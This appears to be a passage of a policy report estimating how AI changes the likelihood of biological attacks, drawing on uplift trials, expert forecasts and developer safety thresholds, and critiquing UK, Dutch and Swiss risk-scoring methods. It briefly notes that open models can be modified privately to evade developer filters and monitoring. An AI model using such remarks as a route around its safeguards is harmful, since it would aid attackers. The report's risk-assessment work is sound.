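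Capability may also be growing. Aum's scientists worked more than 30 years ago, before DNA synthesis was cheap and AI systems could answer technical questions. Their failure shows how hard the work was for them, but a similar group might now find some of it easier.

The record of failure deserves considerable weight when judging the risk from amateur groups over the next two years, because a new tool does not immediately give its users practical skill. It deserves much less weight for trained insiders and for states, which have already shown that they can make these weapons. A single historical rate for all attackers would not accurately describe either category.

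Officials could get more from the record by counting serious attempts as well as years. If ten groups had made a serious attempt at a mass-casualty attack and all had failed, the 95% upper limit on the success rate would be about 26% per attempt. That limit is loose, but counting attempts separates capability from intent. Officials could update the number of attempts using intelligence, and the success rate using evidence about what attackers can do.

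## What AI adds to the likelihood of a biological attack

AI changes the likelihood of a biological attack mainly through the attackers' success rate. The owner of the attack entry therefore needs to estimate the uplift for each kind of attacker, compared with search engines, textbooks and hired experts. Safeguards on AI systems block some of this help, so the owner should use the success rate with those safeguards in place. For each kind of attacker, the calculation is:

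added risk ≈ expected attempts × (success rate with AI − success rate without AI)

The owner then adds up the results for amateurs, trained scientists, organised groups and states. AI could also increase the number of attempts, because people are more likely to try something they think they can do.

The total likelihood of an attack depends heavily on whom AI helps. Suppose, for illustration, that a country faces a 0.5% chance of an attack over two years, of which amateurs contribute 0.05%, trained scientists 0.3% and states 0.15%. If AI triples the amateurs' success rate, the total rises to 0.6% and the UK likelihood score stays at 2. If it triples the trained scientists' success rate, the total rises to 1.1% and the score becomes 3. Experiments on amateurs, which supply most of the laboratory evidence, can therefore show only part of what AI adds to the likelihood.

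### Chatbots, agents and biological design tools

General chatbots can explain methods and suggest solutions to problems in plain language, so they could let more people attempt work that used to require training. Biological design tools are more specialised. They are trained on data such as DNA and protein sequences, and they produce new sequences. Someone still has to judge the output and turn it into a living organism, so for now these tools mainly help people who are already trained.

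In 2025 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the American government, concluded in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* that AI design tools could design fairly simple things such as toxins, but not a new virus from scratch.

Design tools have advanced beyond what the National Academies described. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* (2026), Stanford University and the Arc Institute said in August that AI had helped compose a complete, working genome for the first time. Sixteen of the designs became viruses that infected and killed bacteria. This is still a long way from designing a virus that spreads between people.

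Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, thinks chatbots currently have a relatively limited net effect on biological risk, but that specialised models could change this as they develop. The Greek news site enikos.gr reported his view in its account of a *New York Times* analysis from September 2026.

Chatbots and design tools can affect different scores in a risk assessment. A chatbot that helps more people make a known pathogen raises the likelihood of an attack, while a design tool that helps an expert make a more harmful pathogen may raise the impact without changing the likelihood.

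AI agents, which carry out long tasks using other software, could weaken this distinction by operating design tools for people who could not use them alone. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* notes that there is no public evidence of an agent starting a biological weapons project by itself, obtaining materials for one or running unsupervised experiments to create a dangerous pathogen. The more immediate question for an assessor is how much of a human attacker's work an agent could take over.

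### Novices in the laboratory

Early experiments tested whether chatbots helped people write plans for a biological attack. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review by Peppin and colleagues, describes one by RAND, an American research organisation. RAND gave 45 participants access to either the internet alone or the internet and a chatbot. Plans written with a chatbot did not score significantly higher than those written without one.

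Models have since become much better at biology questions. METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Models can also help novices with biology tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with access to large language models (LLMs) were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

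Making something in a laboratory is much harder than answering questions about it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised controlled trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off.

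The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials. Staff gave them goals but no instructions.

The main test was whether a participant completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with LLMs did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference is far too small to be statistically significant.

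The models may still have helped. On one task, growing human cells, 69% of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the LLM group also finished about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the LLM group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Some participants in that group might have finished the tasks with more time, and an attacker would not be limited to eight weeks.

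So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that LLMs multiplied the success rate by 1.42 for a typical task (95% range 0.74 to 2.62) and by 1.32 for the core sequence as a whole (0.69 to 2.35).

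Each UK likelihood band is about five times as high as the one below it, so multiplying a risk by 2.35, the upper end of that range, can raise its score by one band at most and often will not raise it at all. If an attack had depended only on novices doing work like this with mid-2025 models, AI would have made little difference to the score.

A real attack has more steps than the trial did, and small advantages at each step could compound. If AI multiplied the success rate by 1.42 at each of five independent steps, the chance of completing all five would be nearly six times as high. The trial showed little sign of this, as AI's estimated effect on completing the whole sequence was slightly lower than its estimated effect on one task. But Hong and colleagues left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, including obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so the trial did not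 measure how much AI would help with them.

### Newer models and trained users

The models in the trial are now more than a year old. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reviewed the participants' conversations with these models. It found that the models had often given wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong materials. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

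If the novices in the trial failed partly because the chatbot misled them, and not only because they were clumsy, better models could raise the success rate. The new analysis cannot show by how much, because nobody tested the corrected advice in a laboratory. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published.

Trained scientists may gain more from AI than novices because they can spot a wrong answer and ask better questions. In 2024 OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 people who had biology doctorates and 50 students. Access to the model raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

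Anthropic reported a clearer effect in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's safety tests. It asked biologists with doctorates to write plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with access to AI scored 0.64 on average, while those with only the internet scored 0.37. None of the plans was fully workable. These were written exercises, and the novice results show how much of an advantage on paper can disappear in the laboratory. People who already have laboratory skills may keep more of that advantage, but that also needs testing.

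Developers use such tests to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI said its models were close to being able to substantially increase the likelihood of bioterrorism. The next month Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 multiplied people's scores on a weapons-planning exercise by 2.53, and it released the model with stricter protections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led, notes that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices.

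Anthropic now has separate thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and for novel ones (CB-2). In June 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed the CB-2 threshold.

A company's threshold decision is hard to convert into a probability of attack. A company may sensibly add safeguards because it cannot rule out that its model would seriously help an attacker, without having estimated that an attack is likely. It usually knows much less than an intelligence agency about who might attempt one. Companies also run many of these tests with safeguards off, which measures how much a model could help an attacker who got past them. The owner of a national risk needs a lower estimate that also accounts for attackers who fail to get past the safeguards.

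### Hands-on skill, materials and willing attackers

Sceptics, including Peppin and colleagues in their review, point out that information is only one of the things an attacker needs. Someone with a good plan still has to obtain the materials, do the laboratory work without a teacher and release the pathogen. Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks failed even though the group had money and trained scientists. In the 2025 trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, probably because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching.

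The number of people who attempt an attack may matter even more than their chance of success, and laboratory trials don't measure that number. Suppose two people in the world attempt a mass-casualty biological attack each year, each with a 0.1% chance of success. The yearly risk is about 0.2%. If AI doubles the success rate, the risk rises to about 0.4%. If AI also makes the task look so much easier that 20 people try, the risk rises to about 4%.

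The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports University of Cambridge research which found that Boko Haram militants had used several chatbots, including for designing explosive devices. This is evidence that violent groups are willing to use AI for violence, but the militants wanted help with a kind of weapon they already used. If AI makes bombs as well as pathogens easier to build, it gives a group no obvious reason to switch to disease.

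Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked several attempts to use its models by people who may have wanted to turn pathogens into weapons. According to enikos.gr, some recent requests about pathogens appeared to come from state laboratories abroad. Such reports could eventually help officials count attempts, but they are hard to interpret now because a scientist working on a vaccine may ask many of the same questions as one working on a weapon.

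In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) reply to the argument about skill. They and their SecureBio colleagues, who have about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, warn that biosecurity professionals may rely too much on attackers being inexperienced. They think the simplest kind of biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, which people can learn.

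In the 2025 trial, over 90% of both groups failed to complete the core sequence, even with a laboratory and materials provided. Hong and colleagues had also expected beginners to struggle with growing cells, which people traditionally learn from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it in eight weeks. The sceptics still have the better case on amateurs, at least for the models tested so far. Their argument about skill is much less reassuring when applied to people who already work in laboratories.

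### Expert estimates of the risk

Any estimate of the likelihood of the whole chain, from intent to outbreak, has to rely on judgement. The largest study of this kind is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong tournament records to estimate the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

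The median expert put the risk at 0.3%. The institute then asked what the risk would be if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about problems in virology experiments. The median answer was 1.5%, five times as high.

The UK scores the likelihood of attacks over two years, so the yearly figures need converting. A risk of 0.3% a year becomes 1 − 0.997², or about 0.6%, which scores 2. A risk of 1.5% a year becomes 1 − 0.985², or about 3%, which scores 3. On these figures, AI raises the likelihood score by one point.

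The example is only illustrative, because its figures cover the whole world. In the table, "share" means the proportion of these epidemics that the UK would count as attacks on Britain.

| Share | Two-year chance at 0.3% a year | Score | Two-year chance at 1.5% a year | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.6% | 2 | 3.0% | 3 |
| Half | 0.3% | 2 | 1.5% | 3 |
| One in five | 0.12% | 1 | 0.6% | 2 |
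| One in 20 | 0.03% | 1 | 0.15% | 1 |

If the UK's share is as low as one in 20, a fivefold increase in the danger would not change the score, because the chances before and after the increase both fall in the lowest band. Some of the epidemics might also be accidents, because the institute's summary does not define "human-caused", and in a later survey the institute used the term for both deliberate releases and laboratory leaks.

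AI has already passed the test that experts were asked to imagine it passing when they raised their estimate to 1.5%. The institute and SecureBio found that o3 matched the top team of virologists in April 2025, although most of the experts had not expected this until after 2030. The yearly risk is not necessarily 1.5% now. The institute asked the experts to suppose that AI passed the test in early 2026, and because this was years earlier than most of them expected, they may have pictured AI that was much better at other things too. Passing the test so early may also mean that it is a weaker sign of danger than they had assumed.

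The later survey supports this caution. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed 77 people about the 2025 laboratory trial before its results were known. Their median estimate of the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage was 0.3%, even though o3 had already passed the virology test. This panel and the earlier one had different members, so their figures may match partly by chance.

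After learning the trial's results, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. The modest change is reasonable because this one trial could show little about trained attackers or later models.

In the earlier study, forecasters underestimated how soon AI would match experts on a test, but before the trial they overestimated how much it would help novices in the laboratory. The median forecaster expected 27% of novices with LLMs to complete the core tasks, and only 5% did. Virologists were the least accurate, with a median forecast of 40%. National assessors should therefore estimate separately how capable the models will be and how much they will help someone doing laboratory work, and should not assume that biology specialists will best predict either.

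Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters to suppose that a repeat of the trial found that LLMs raised the success rate from 5% to 25%. The forecasters' median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold increase in the success rate little more than doubled the estimated risk. That would follow, for example, if people like the trial's novices accounted for a third of the original risk, since multiplying that third by five and leaving the rest unchanged gives 2.3 times the total. The forecasters did not expect such a large effect soon. Their median forecast for the LLM group was a 7% success rate in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

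*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models the risk from lone attackers only, using historical cases and expert estimates. If AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also did well in a study of attack planning, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. Over two years, that means a rise from about 0.2%, on the border between scores 1 and 2, to 1.2%, which scores 3.

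The 2025 trial suggests that mid-2025 models did not meet that condition. The success rate in the LLM group was 1.4 percentage points lower than in the internet group, and a 95% interval calculated from the published numbers runs from about 10 points lower to 7 points higher. That range excludes an increase of 10 points, and the trial's tasks were easier than making influenza would be.

The figures that have attracted most attention are much higher. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts for a project by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. For "weapons and cyberattacks", the experts' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 was 21% if governments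 and companies took no further precautions, and 12% if they took practical, affordable ones.

At a constant rate, 21% over five years is about 9% over two, which would score 4. Using this figure for biological attack would be a serious mistake, because the category also includes cyber attacks, autonomous weapons, and chemical, nuclear and explosive weapons. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or severe harm to something intangible, such as democracy. A large cyber attack that killed nobody could therefore qualify.

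Saeri and colleagues also report averages, while the forecasting studies report medians. If nine experts say 1% and one says 50%, the median is 1% but the average is 5.9%. The researchers describe their figures as summaries of belief rather than real-world frequencies.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that almost all the AI leaders it asks in private name a deadly pathogen as the risk they fear most. In June 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were among those who signed an open letter about AI-derived biological weapons. These leaders know more than most people about what their systems can do, so officials should take their warning seriously. But people fear an outcome for its severity as well as its likelihood, and Axios describes the scenario as plausible rather than likely.

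The range of estimates is more useful to an assessor than any single figure. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the forecasters put the yearly risk between 0.005% and 1%. Over two years, that is roughly 0.01% to 2%, which covers scores 1, 2 and 3, so a register that printed only a score of 2 would leave out most of the disagreement.

### How far safeguards lower the estimate

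The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts to imagine that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus. They put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 1.25%, or 0.4% if AI companies had to keep their leading models closed and protect them against attempts to bypass their safeguards, and suppliers of synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders. Over two years, these risks are about 2.5% and 0.8%, which score 3 and 2 on the UK likelihood scale.

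Governments have met only part of that condition. The United States had imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA by November 2026, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. But anyone can download an open model and change it in private. An attacker who does so avoids the developer's filters, user checks and monitoring all at once. These protections, like those in a laboratory, therefore do not fail independently. The relevant success rate for that attacker is the one achieved with the best open model, whatever safeguards the leading closed models have.

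RAND also warns that no single safeguard is enough and, according to Hindustan Times, recommends layers of protection, including limiting access, screening materials, detecting misuse and deterrence. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis that has nine layers and treats lone attackers separately from states. Cutting off information and materials may block a lone attacker, but governments mostly have to deter a state programme. In the likelihood calculation, blocking lowers the success rate and deterrence lowers the number of attempts. An owner should therefore not reduce the estimate for states just because chatbots are better at refusing dangerous requests.

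The UK may soon have better evidence for these adjustments. In autumn 2026 it set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. Part of the lab's job is to make sure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon. The most useful experiment it could run for the national assessment would be to repeat the 2025 trial with current models, and with trained scientists as well as novices. Because the tests would include models from two of the lab's funders, officials should have outside experts review the results before changing a score.

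## How impact is measured

The UK's seven impact dimensions are meant to put very different harms on one scale. For example, a pandemic fills hospitals and keeps people away from work, while a cyber attack on a water company might kill few people but leave a city without running water for weeks.

Human welfare covers deaths, injuries, illness and people who have to leave their homes. Essential services include health care, transport, energy, water, food, education and banking. The economic dimension covers financial damage, including lost working hours. The behavioural dimension covers public outrage and changes in how people act. The security dimension covers strain on the police, armed forces, borders and courts. International order includes damage to the UK's foreign relations, breaches of international law, and migration. The seventh dimension is harm to the environment.

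Officials break most dimensions into indicators and score each from 0 to 5. In the older guidance that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry made public, human welfare has nine indicators. Three are deaths in the UK, casualties in the UK, and pressure on the services that handle the dead. The other six mostly concern evacuation, shelter and British nationals in trouble abroad. After COVID-19, the UK government added an indicator for its own ability to deliver services and updated the one for education and children's services. Officials also collect evidence on harm to vulnerable groups, which they describe in words but do not score.

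The Cabinet Office's *2019 National Security Risk Assessment* (2019), a classified document that the Inquiry also released in part, shows how two diseases scored. The table gives each disease's total indicator score in each dimension and the highest possible total.

| Dimension | Influenza-type pandemic | Emerging infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| Human welfare | 20 / 45 | 9 / 45 |
| Behaviour | 9 / 10 | 6 / 10 |
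| Essential services | 56 / 125 | 21 / 125 |
| Security | 19 / 25 | 0 / 25 |
| International order | 4 / 30 | 0 / 30 |
| Environment | 0 / 5 | 0 / 5 |
| Economy | 5 / 5 | 4 / 5 |
| Total | 113 / 245 | 40 / 245 |
| Overall impact score | 5 | 3 |

Officials expected the pandemic to cause 820,000 excess deaths in the UK, but it received less than half of the available points for human welfare. It received few points for evacuation and shelter because a pandemic does not destroy houses. These totals, which officials call the breadth of impact, are therefore a much better measure of how many kinds of harm an event causes than of how many people it kills.

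### The thresholds for deaths and money

The UK government publishes thresholds for three indicators, as examples.

| Score | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8 | 1–18 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 9–40 | 17–80 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions |
| 5 | More than 1,000 | More than 2,000 | Tens of billions |

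These figures come from the 2023 register, where some casualty bands overlap slightly. They seem to have stayed the same since. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in the 2026 register a "moderate" impact (a score of 3) still means up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost in the hundreds of millions.

Each threshold for deaths is about five times as high as the one before, while each threshold for cost is ten times as high. The implied monetary value of a death therefore rises with the size of the disaster. Score 1 begins at one death or £1 million, while score 5 begins at about 1,000 deaths or £10 billion, which is £10 million per death. The government gives no reason for the increase, which may be a side effect of choosing round numbers.

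Readers have no comparable thresholds for public outrage, international order or most essential services. An AI disinformation campaign would do much of its harm in these areas. An outside expert can check whether 300 deaths should score 4, but has no threshold for checking whether a collapse of trust in an election should get the same score.

### How seven scores become one

The UK government's 2023 register says only that officials combine the scores. Its 2026 guide adds that impact is "driven by the most severe consequences" across the seven dimensions. Neither document gives a formula, so nobody outside government can recalculate a score.

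The 2019 results rule out the two simplest formulas, at least for that year. If officials had used the highest score on any dimension, the emerging disease would have scored 4 overall, matching its score for economic cost, but it scored 3. If they had averaged the highest score from each dimension and rounded to the nearest whole number, the pandemic could not have received its overall score of 5. It scored 0 for the environment and at most 4 for international order, so even with a 5 on each of the other five dimensions, its average would have been 29/7, or about 4.1.

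Later scores also suggest that one very severe harm may not be enough for an overall 5. In 2019 the Cabinet Office planned for up to 2,000 excess deaths in a heatwave and up to 1,500 from poor air quality. Both would score 5 for deaths on the 2023 thresholds, but in the 2023 register heatwaves scored 4 overall and poor air quality scored 3. Officials may have lowered their estimates of deaths in the meantime. If they did not, the narrower range of harm from these events must have lowered their overall scores.

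Under such a formula, a biological attack that killed 1,500 people but left power, water and transport running could score lower than a national power failure with fewer deaths and more disruption. That may be right for emergency planners, who have to keep services going, but it would mislead anyone using the score to compare the danger to life.

A change of formula can also move a risk on the matrix when the danger has not changed. In 2019 the Cabinet Office warned readers that an influenza pandemic was among the risks that had moved because of changes in method.

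Better evidence can move a score even further. The impact score for failure of the water supply rose from 1 in the 2023 register to 5 in 2026, after officials found that it would disrupt essential services much more than they had thought. Harm that spreads from one service to another is hard to estimate, and large cyber attacks, including those that use AI, would do much of their damage this way. The current score of 3 for a cyber attack on water infrastructure could therefore be too low.

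### The ceiling

An event that kills 1,001 people gets the top score for deaths, and an event that kills more people cannot score higher. The overall score has a ceiling too, because officials calculate it from scores that stop at 5, whatever formula they use.

Extending the scale upwards would show how much information is lost. If each new band's upper limit were five times the previous one, score 5 would end at 5,000 deaths, score 6 at 25,000, and so on.

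| Deaths in the UK | Actual score for deaths | Score on the extended scale |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5 | 5 |
| 200,000 | 5 | 8 |
| 840,000 (the official pandemic scenario) | 5 | 9 |
| 20 million | 5 | 11 |

The last event would kill about 30% of the UK population, 10,000 times as many people as the first, but both get the same score on the official scale. The scale for economic cost also gives very different events the same score. A pandemic costing £1.9 trillion, which is UKHSA's estimate, would score 5, and so would a disaster costing £20 billion.

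In 2026 a failure of the water supply and a pandemic had the same scores on the matrix, 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood. A long loss of water could be a catastrophe, but officials probably do not expect it to do as much harm as a disease that kills 840,000 people.

Because impact scores are capped at 5, replacing the current pandemic scenario with a worse one could make the entry less prominent on the matrix. Suppose the new scenario were an engineered virus that infected as many people but killed 10% of them instead of 2.5%. Deaths would rise from about 840,000 to 3.35 million, but the impact score would stay at 5. The likelihood score would probably fall, because such a virus is less likely than an ordinary pandemic. Officials accepted in 2019 that pandemics "significantly more serious" than their scenario were possible, but they listed them as a variation and did not score them.

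It also means that the UK scale can register AI making a moderate attack severe, but not AI making a severe attack far worse. Suppose a cyber attack on one water company would kill 150 people, and AI let the same group attack ten companies at once. Deaths would rise to 1,500 and the score for deaths from 3 to 5. But if a biological design tool helped an expert turn an attack that would have killed 2,000 people into one that killed two million, the impact score would not change.

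For laboratory leaks, the ceiling makes the difference in scores between a contained outbreak and a pandemic too small. The official laboratory scenario scores 2 for impact, and a leak that caused the officials' standard pandemic would score three points higher. Three points normally mean about 125 times as many deaths, but the pandemic would kill about 21,000 times as many people as the laboratory scenario if that scenario killed 40, the most that a score of 2 for deaths allows.

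There are good grounds for the ceiling in emergency planning. Under the guidance released by the Inquiry, officials use the matrix to decide which risks need their own plan and which they can cover with general preparations. Any event that kills more than 1,000 people is likely to need its own plan, so a higher score would not change the decision. Officials also keep the raw figures in the 2019 assessment's planning assumptions, which set out the largest number of deaths, casualties and other consequences that the country should prepare for. These list the 820,000 deaths alongside 32.8 million casualties, and a planner would use those numbers to work out how many mortuary places to provide. The Cabinet Office told readers to concentrate on such planning rather than on a risk's position on the matrix.

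The defence fails when officials use the scores to set priorities among the worst risks. The 2026 list of the most significant risks depends partly on impact scores, which do not distinguish between the most severe events. The Royal Academy of Engineering wants decisions to depend more on impact and preparedness and less on likelihood. This is sensible for threats such as biological attack, whose likelihood is very uncertain, but it makes the ceiling on impact scores a more serious fault. Officials could fix much of it by adding two or three scores above 5, or by printing the estimated number of deaths beside every 5.

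### Dutch letters and Swiss francs

The *National Risk Assessment* (2025) from RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, measures impact against six national security interests that the state wants to protect: territorial security, physical security, economic security, ecological security, social and political stability, and the international legal order. Deaths and illness come under physical security. Social and political stability means a society in which people can live together undisturbed and enjoy the benefits of the Dutch democratic system, so damage to democracy has a clearer place here than in the UK's list.

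Dutch analysts grade the harm to each national interest from A to E, where E is the worst. They convert the grades to numbers, weight each interest and add up the results. In a simplified example, E is worth 1, each less severe grade is worth a third of the next worse one, and the six interests have equal weight. A pandemic graded E for physical and economic security, D for social and political stability and nothing for the rest scores (1 + 1 + 1/3)/6, or about 0.39. A biological attack that kills a great many people but does no other serious harm gets a single E and scores 0.17. A hostile state's campaign of sabotage and disinformation graded D on all six interests scores 0.33, twice as much as the attack.

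Different weights can reverse that order. If physical security counted three times as much as each of the other interests, the attack would score 0.38 and overtake the campaign. The right weight depends on how much a society values lives compared with territory or democratic stability, so no calculation can establish it. When the weights are explicit, people can argue about them and test whether a different choice would change the ranking. The UK's formula must also give some harms more influence than others, but readers cannot see how much more.

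The Dutch method's lettered scale also has a top category, which has started at 10,000 deaths. The scale therefore separates 2,000 deaths from 200,000, which the UK scale does not, but it puts 200,000 and two million in the same category.

Switzerland's Federal Office for Civil Protection uses money as the common unit. Its analysts estimate the damage on a set of indicators, including deaths, people in need of help, damaged ecosystems, economic losses, interrupted supplies and loss of trust in the state. They multiply each by a price, which stands for what society would pay to avoid one unit of that damage, and add the results:

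total damage = (deaths × price per death) + (people needing help × price per person) + … + economic losses

To compare the methods, the table applies the infection and fatality rates from the UK's pandemic scenario to all three countries. It counts only deaths and uses an illustrative Swiss price of 5 million francs for each one. The last two rows show the result if the pathogen were ten times less or ten times more deadly.

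| | UK | Netherlands | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 67 million | 18 million | 9 million |
| People ill | 33.5 million | 9 million | 4.5 million |
| Deaths | 840,000 | 225,000 | 112,500 |
| Result | 5 | E | 560 billion francs |
| A tenth of the deaths | 5 | E | 56 billion francs |
| Ten times the deaths | 5 | E | 5.6 trillion francs |

Only the Swiss result changes with deadliness. At the same 5 million francs per death, 2,000, 200,000 and 20 million deaths would come to 10 billion, 1 trillion and 100 trillion francs, which preserves the differences that the UK scale removes.

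The largest of these figures are useful for ranking, because they put larger disasters far above smaller ones, but they should not be treated as budgets. Economists usually work out the price of a death from what people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk, for example by buying a safer car. Multiplying that price by 20 million gives the last death the same weight as the first, even though hospitals, food supply and government might have stopped working by then. The total is also more than any country could pay.

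Damage that nobody can count is also harder to price. An analyst can count deaths, but has to judge how serious a loss of trust in the state would be and then choose a price for it. If analysts sort such harm into classes before pricing it, the price cannot rise above that of the top class, however severe the harm. A Swiss-style total would therefore measure the harm from a deadly engineered pandemic better than the harm from AI misuse that mainly damaged democracy.

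### Deaths abroad

The UK government says its scores focus primarily on harm at home, even when the event happens in another country. In the older guidance, the indicator for deaths and casualties abroad covers only British nationals. The international order dimension measures the consequences of a foreign disaster for diplomacy, development and migration, not the number of foreigners who die. The influenza pandemic scenario in the 2019 assessment was modelled on the 1918 pandemic, which killed tens of millions of people worldwide. The scenario scored 4 out of 30 for international order.

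Planners have sensible reasons to leave out foreign deaths. British hospitals, councils and emergency services use the assessment to decide what to prepare for, and they will not treat patients in other countries. Foreign governments make their own assessments. If every death counted equally, distant wars, famines and earthquakes could fill the top of the list, and a Yorkshire council would learn little from it about what to do. When a foreign disaster affects Britain through infection, trade or migration, the assessment already counts those effects.

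These reasons are much weaker when Britain could be the source of the harm. The UK has less than 1% of the world's population, so if a virus escaped from a British laboratory and spread evenly around the world, more than 99% of the deaths would happen abroad and the impact score would leave them out. A government deciding how strictly to regulate that laboratory should not ignore those deaths, and no foreign government can regulate the laboratory in its place. The same is true of British rules on ordering synthetic DNA or on releasing AI models that could help an attacker anywhere.

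Officials could keep the domestic score for emergency planning and, for risks that British policy can reduce at the source, add an estimate of worldwide deaths. Hospitals would still have the figures they need, and ministers would see how many deaths prevention could avert.

### Lasting loss of institutions

UK officials take the duration of harm into account when they score it, and their scenarios usually include a recovery time. This works for a flooded town or a broken power grid, but less well when a country loses something it may never get back, such as elections that people trust or courts that the government obeys. A faction that used AI systems for surveillance and propaganda might do this kind of damage without killing many people. Public outrage might be short-lived, because people could become afraid to express it.

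One argument for leaving out losses such as press freedom or democracy is that they are hard to measure. Officials can count the weeks a hospital is closed, but there is no accepted unit for the loss of a free press. Civil servants might also find it awkward to score threats to democracy when their own ministers could be among those threats. And few emergency plans would help, since measures such as stockpiling supplies cannot restore constitutional government.

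But leaving out a harm because it is hard to measure amounts to scoring it at zero, which is also a judgement and probably a worse one. The Dutch include political stability among their six interests. The UK's 2026 register goes some way towards this, with an entry for interference in the democratic process. Officials could improve on the present method without a precise number by marking any scenario from which recovery might be impossible, and asking experts outside government to make that judgement. Without such a mark, an election that officials can rerun in a month and one that ends free elections could both score 5 for public outrage.

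### Harm to future people

Some disasters would also harm people who are not yet alive, who might grow up in a poorer country or, if the catastrophe were large enough, never be born. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everybody, both of which would score 5 on the UK scale. He argued that the difference between them is much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war prevents all future generations.

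Including future generations is difficult because the number of people who might ever live is so uncertain, and possibly so large, that even a tiny chance of human extinction could outweigh every other entry. The ranking would then depend almost entirely on guesses about one or two risks. Economists often discount future harm, but the result depends heavily on the rate. At 3.5% a year, £1 million of damage in 100 years' time counts as about £32,000 today, compared with about £370,000 at 1%. Including future generations also raises a democratic objection, because present voters pay for the preparations and may not agree to put the interests of possible people above their own.

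The main reply is that governments already act for future generations when they bury nuclear waste or cut carbon emissions, so refusing to do so for pandemics would be inconsistent. Future people cannot vote or lobby, and a national assessment is one of the few places where officials could routinely consider their interests.

For engineered pandemics, however, much of this dispute can wait. The UK's impact score is capped, so it does not yet distinguish 2,000 deaths from 20 million, even among people living in Britain today. Removing the cap would raise the worst pandemics well above other disasters, whatever the country owes to foreigners or later generations. The dispute becomes important when officials have to decide how much more to spend on preventing a disaster that would kill everyone than on preventing one that most people would survive.

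## How low-probability, high-impact risks are compared

An impact scale that stops at 5 causes the most trouble when officials compare a rare catastrophe with a smaller, more likely disaster. The table describes two hypothetical risks over the same five years.

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths if it happens | 2,000 | 500,000 |
| Chance over five years | 10% | 0.1% |
| Expected deaths | 200 | 500 |
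| UK score for deaths | 5 | 5 |
| UK likelihood score | 4 | 1 |

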